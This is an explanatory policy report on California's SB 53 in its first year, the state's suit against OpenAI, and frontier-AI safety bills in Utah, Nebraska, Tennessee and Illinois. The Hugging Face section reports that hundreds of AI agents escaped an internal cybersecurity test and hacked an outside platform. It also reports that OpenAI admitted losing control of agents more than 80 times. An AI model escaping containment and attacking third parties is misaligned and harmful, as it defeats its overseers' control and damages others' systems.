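### The law in its first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said the rating required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

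OpenAI denied any violation, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It said the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. Calvin replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The dispute illustrates a weakness in Doris's argument. The company that wrote the promise was also the first to interpret it, and vague wording worked in its favour.

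In May 2026 OpenAI published a new document to meet the law's requirements, the Frontier Governance Framework. It commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories:

- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that by September OpenAI had published no such tiers for its major releases since May, including GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project now alleged at least three violations that year. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and that its safety work was still based on an older document, its Preparedness Framework. It had published assessments under that framework, but the Midas Project said they did not cover loss of control.

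This accusation is stronger than the first because it depends less on interpretation. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. In this case the law also did part of what Doris promised, since outsiders could compare OpenAI's published commitments with its published results.

### The Hugging Face attack

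The law's incident reporting requirement failed to cover a more serious case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

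Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because an incident could be reportable under the vetoed bill even if no one was hurt. But the incident had to raise the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack did.

Outside investigators examined the attack, but on terms OpenAI set. According to Mission Local, the research groups METR and Redwood Research could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. SB 1047's yearly audits might not have caught the problem in time, but OpenAI could not have limited their scope this way.

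Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Newsom's office replied to criticism by saying the law was meant to be updated as threats changed. Later that month, OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

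### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and later served a subpoena, announced in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November, and the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

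The suit appears to rest mainly on laws other than SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 may still play a part, because unfair competition claims can draw on breaches of other statutes and some of the allegations resemble SB 53 violations. For example, the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies and making misleading statements about its safeguards. But the state sued under general laws that let it seek an injunction over dangerous conduct, a power closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been announced by early December 2026.

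The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. According to the attorney general, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

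## Which bills has the group backed in other states, and what became of them?

In 2026 the Secure AI Project backed bills on frontier models in Republican-led Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee and in Democratic-led Illinois. All four bills started with SB 53's core duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents, then added others. Only the Illinois bill became law.

| Bill | Lead sponsor | Main additions to SB 53 | Outcome |
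|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Rep. Doug Fiefia, Republican | Child protection plans, higher fines for repeat violations | Died when the session closed on 6 March |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Sen. Tanya Storer, Republican | Child safety plans, power for the attorney general to update definitions | Replaced in committee by a chatbot bill, indefinitely postponed on 17 April |
| Tennessee SB 2171 and HB 1898 | Sen. Ken Yager, Republican (Senate version) | Child safety plans | Narrowed, passed the House 94–0, died in the Senate |
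| Illinois SB 315 | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen, Democrat | Yearly third-party audits from 2028 | Signed on 6 July |

### Why three of the bills covered child safety

The Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills dealt with catastrophic risk and also, unlike SB 53, with the harm that chatbots can do to children. One reason they covered children was an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and declare the states that had them ineligible for certain broadband funds. By June 2026 the task force existed but Commerce had published no list, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

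The administration made an exception for some state laws that protect children. Storer told a committee hearing that her bill complied with the order because of this exception, the Nebraska Legislature reported. Andrew Doris, the Secure AI Project's senior policy analyst, said Tennessee's bill also qualified because it dealt with child safety and transparency and set no rules for how companies build models, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026).

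Child safety was also popular with legislators. They introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, and at least a dozen became law, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). In Nebraska, child safety brought the Secure AI Project allies such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. The combination was not only a tactic for Republican states, since an earlier Illinois bill, SB 3261, also included a child protection plan, as IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* notes.

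The exception protected only half of each bill. An opponent could accept the provisions on children and remove those on frontier models.

### Utah

Fiefia, a first-term legislator who used to work for Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. A revised text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), closely follows SB 53 and has nearly the same thresholds for computing, revenue and catastrophic harm. But it would also have required a large frontier developer to have a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that was likely to attract minors. The developer would have had to report cases in which the chatbot treated a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. Fines would have reached $1 million for a first violation and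 $3 million for each later one.

The bill was also stricter than SB 53 on catastrophic risk. It would have required companies to report the theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, and a loss of control that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. Wording like this might have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI did not have to report under SB 53.

Doris registered as a Utah lobbyist in October 2025. The group also hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. With Encode, it commissioned a poll of Utah voters from the firm Public Opinion Strategies. The Deseret News (2026) reported these results:

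- more than 90% supported every part of HB 286, about 80% of them strongly;
- 78% wanted legislators to give priority to AI safety bills;
- 71% worried that the state would regulate AI too little;
- 61% opposed Trump's order against state AI laws.

The two groups commissioned the poll to promote the bill, and the Washington Examiner reports that Encode paid for it. According to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, the sponsors publicised a question about whether developers should have safety protocols "to manage critical risks and protect children", and 90% of respondents supported the idea. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result does not show how many voters would support rules on catastrophic risk alone. It also does not show how many would blame a legislator who let the bill die.

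On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader in the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it called "unfixable". The letter gave no legal reason. Axios' *Scoop* reports that officials also urged Fiefia in several conversations to drop the bill and, according to one source, offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

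Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to protest against the pressure on Utah and other states. The bill still died when the session closed, which KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* dates to 6 March. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) quotes Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blaming the White House's "mid-session attack memo".

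The letter probably hurt HB 286's chances a lot, but the bill had met objections before the letter arrived. In January Cullimore told the Deseret News that the bill might influence how companies develop future models, and that Utah preferred a "super light touch". He also thought it might conflict with the intent of Trump's order. Even without the letter, HB 286 might have struggled in the Senate, where a separate chatbot bill, HB 438, fell three votes short after passing the House 68–1. Fiefia said he would keep refining his approach with industry before the next session.

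### Nebraska

Storer's bill set child safety duties for large chatbot providers, whether or not they trained frontier models. It also let the attorney general update the law's main definitions starting in 2027, a power that California's legislature had removed from SB 53. Doris and the Nebraska attorney general's office testified for the bill on 9 February, and nobody testified against it.

The committee then advanced LB 1083 by 7–0, but without any of its duties on frontier developers. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) shows that an amendment had replaced Storer's entire text with LB 939, Senator Dave Murman's bill on chatbots with humanlike features.

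The replacement was tougher than the original in one respect. It would have placed a fiduciary duty on chatbot platforms, a legal obligation to put users' interests ahead of profit, and let users and parents sue for at least $100 to $10,000 per incident. These provisions are much closer to a liability law than to a transparency law. The committee was evidently willing to regulate AI companies strictly, though not for catastrophic risk.

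Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that White House officials had contacted Nebraska lawmakers to seek changes, though it is not clear whether they asked for this amendment. The legislature indefinitely postponed the bill on 17 April, and LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) lists it as failed.

### Tennessee

The Tennessee bill required public safety plans from large frontier developers and child safety plans from large chatbot providers. Doris told the state's AI Advisory Council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the text then before the Senate included its feedback. StateScoop could not establish which changes the White House had suggested, but found that amendments had narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk and exempted chatbots used in video games and customer service. Under the amended bill, companies would also publish summaries of their safety practices instead of fuller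 internal disclosures.

According to Axios, Yager told a committee on 7 April that a phone call that morning had led to an amendment deleting parts of his bill, which now regulated "only chatbots". StateScoop's later article still described duties for frontier developers, but Yager was explaining his own bill, so his account is probably the better guide to the Senate version. If he was right, the Senate bill had lost its provisions on catastrophic risk, much as Nebraska's had.

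The Senate sent its version back to committee on 15 April. A day later the House adopted three amendments and passed its version 94–0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The vote is therefore weak evidence of support for the bill as introduced. The Senate's only further action was a formal first reading, and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate bill as dead on 24 April.

### The lobbying campaign

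In April the Washington Examiner used public records to argue that the Secure AI Project and Encode were running coordinated campaigns in the three Republican-led states. In Nebraska they hired the same lobbying firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady, within days of each other in early January. Together they spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March. In Tennessee they also appeared to share a firm, and they ran a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which promoted a poll showing strong support for the bill.

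The newspaper also reported that Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign on 14 January, days before he introduced HB 286. Encode later used the Utah poll in mass texts urging voters to contact their representatives.

There is good evidence that the two groups coordinated, which is not surprising because they had co-sponsored SB 53. The evidence on the donation is weaker. Encode made the donation, and the newspaper showed only that it came close in time to the bill. The newspaper's case for ties to the left is stronger for Encode, which has received grants from liberal donors, than for the Secure AI Project.

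Scott Wisor, a policy director at the Secure AI Project, answered that 91% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats supported HB 286. A spokesman added that public support probably explained much of the "inbound interest" the group received from elected officials. Politicians may often have approached the group first, as this implies, but it had registered lobbyists in all three states before the bills appeared there, so it was also looking for sponsors or preparing to support the bills.

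### Illinois and the audit requirement

Although the Illinois bill went further than SB 53, it passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start in 2028.

Illinois SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year to judge whether it has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. The auditor must also examine internal controls and identify any material failures to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The audit requirement is the main check that California's legislature removed from SB 53, and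 it takes effect in Illinois two years earlier than California had planned.

The Secure AI Project's role is better documented here than in California. Wisor testified that three leading companies had reported in their own evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the sponsors then amended the bill on the recommendations of the group, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments set out who could act as an auditor and what an audit should include, delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. It is not known which of these changes the group requested.

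Wisor argued for audits in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, saying that AI companies "grade their own homework". An auditor with access to internal records can see whether a company did what it promised, but people who read only its published documents usually cannot.

NetChoice, a technology trade association, asked Pritzker to veto the bill or remove its audit requirement. NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026) noted that the bill requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and argued that frontier model safety has no such standards, no body that certifies auditors and no agreed audit method. Companies would therefore, it argued, risk fines of up to $3 million for failing to complete audits that nobody yet knew how to perform.

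Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of smaller AI companies, objected to the cost for startups. The $500 million revenue threshold mostly resolves this concern for now, though Kudon expected more companies to cross it as the industry grows.

Supporters of the law replied to NetChoice that auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will create demand for their services. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, said that an auditing industry was already developing, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Supporters also said that the auditor's task is modest. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that an auditor compares a company's conduct with its own published framework and need not decide whether the model is safe.

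The second reply is convincing only if the framework is specific. An auditor can check whether a company ran a named test before releasing a model. But the NYU centre itself complains that some frameworks contain statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check. Audits may give companies another reason to write vaguely. The centre suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, but the guidance would not be binding.

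Wisor also acknowledged after the signing that a company could fully comply with its own framework, pass its audit, and still release something dangerous. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), he said he wanted outside evaluators to assess the risks directly and judge whether a model was ready for release. This would bring back part of what SB 1047 had tried to do.

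### Do modest bills succeed?

*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared six state bills with international rules and company commitments. It found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. SB 1047 and SB 53 fit this pattern, as does New York's RAISE Act, whose final version dropped its audit requirement and its ban on releasing high-risk models.

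Utah is an exception. Its HB 286 failed even though it was similar to SB 53 and most of the companies it covered had already promised to write safety plans. CSIS left Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee out of its sample, so its finding rests mainly on states whose leaders were willing to defy the White House. Being modest may help a bill, but it was not enough in Utah, where Republican leaders had to weigh the president's opposition.

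The child safety duties and higher fines in HB 286 may not explain why it failed. Illinois has the same maximum fines and also requires audits, and the White House objected to HB 286 as a whole without proposing a milder version.

Support from OpenAI and Anthropic also helped the Illinois bill. Both testified for it, and OpenAI wanted California, New York and Illinois to set a common standard that could serve as a national one. CSIS's idea of mirroring industry practice may therefore matter mostly because it wins over the largest developers. The two companies accepted audits that other technology companies fought, so their support did not depend on the bill being as weak as SB 53.

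Despite the resistance in Utah, Republican Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah joined two Democrats on 19 November 2026 in publishing an outline of a federal bill, the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks and let states adopt stronger rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The announcement does not credit the Secure AI Project with any part in the bill, and no role for the group is documented in New York's RAISE Act or Michigan's pending HB 4668.
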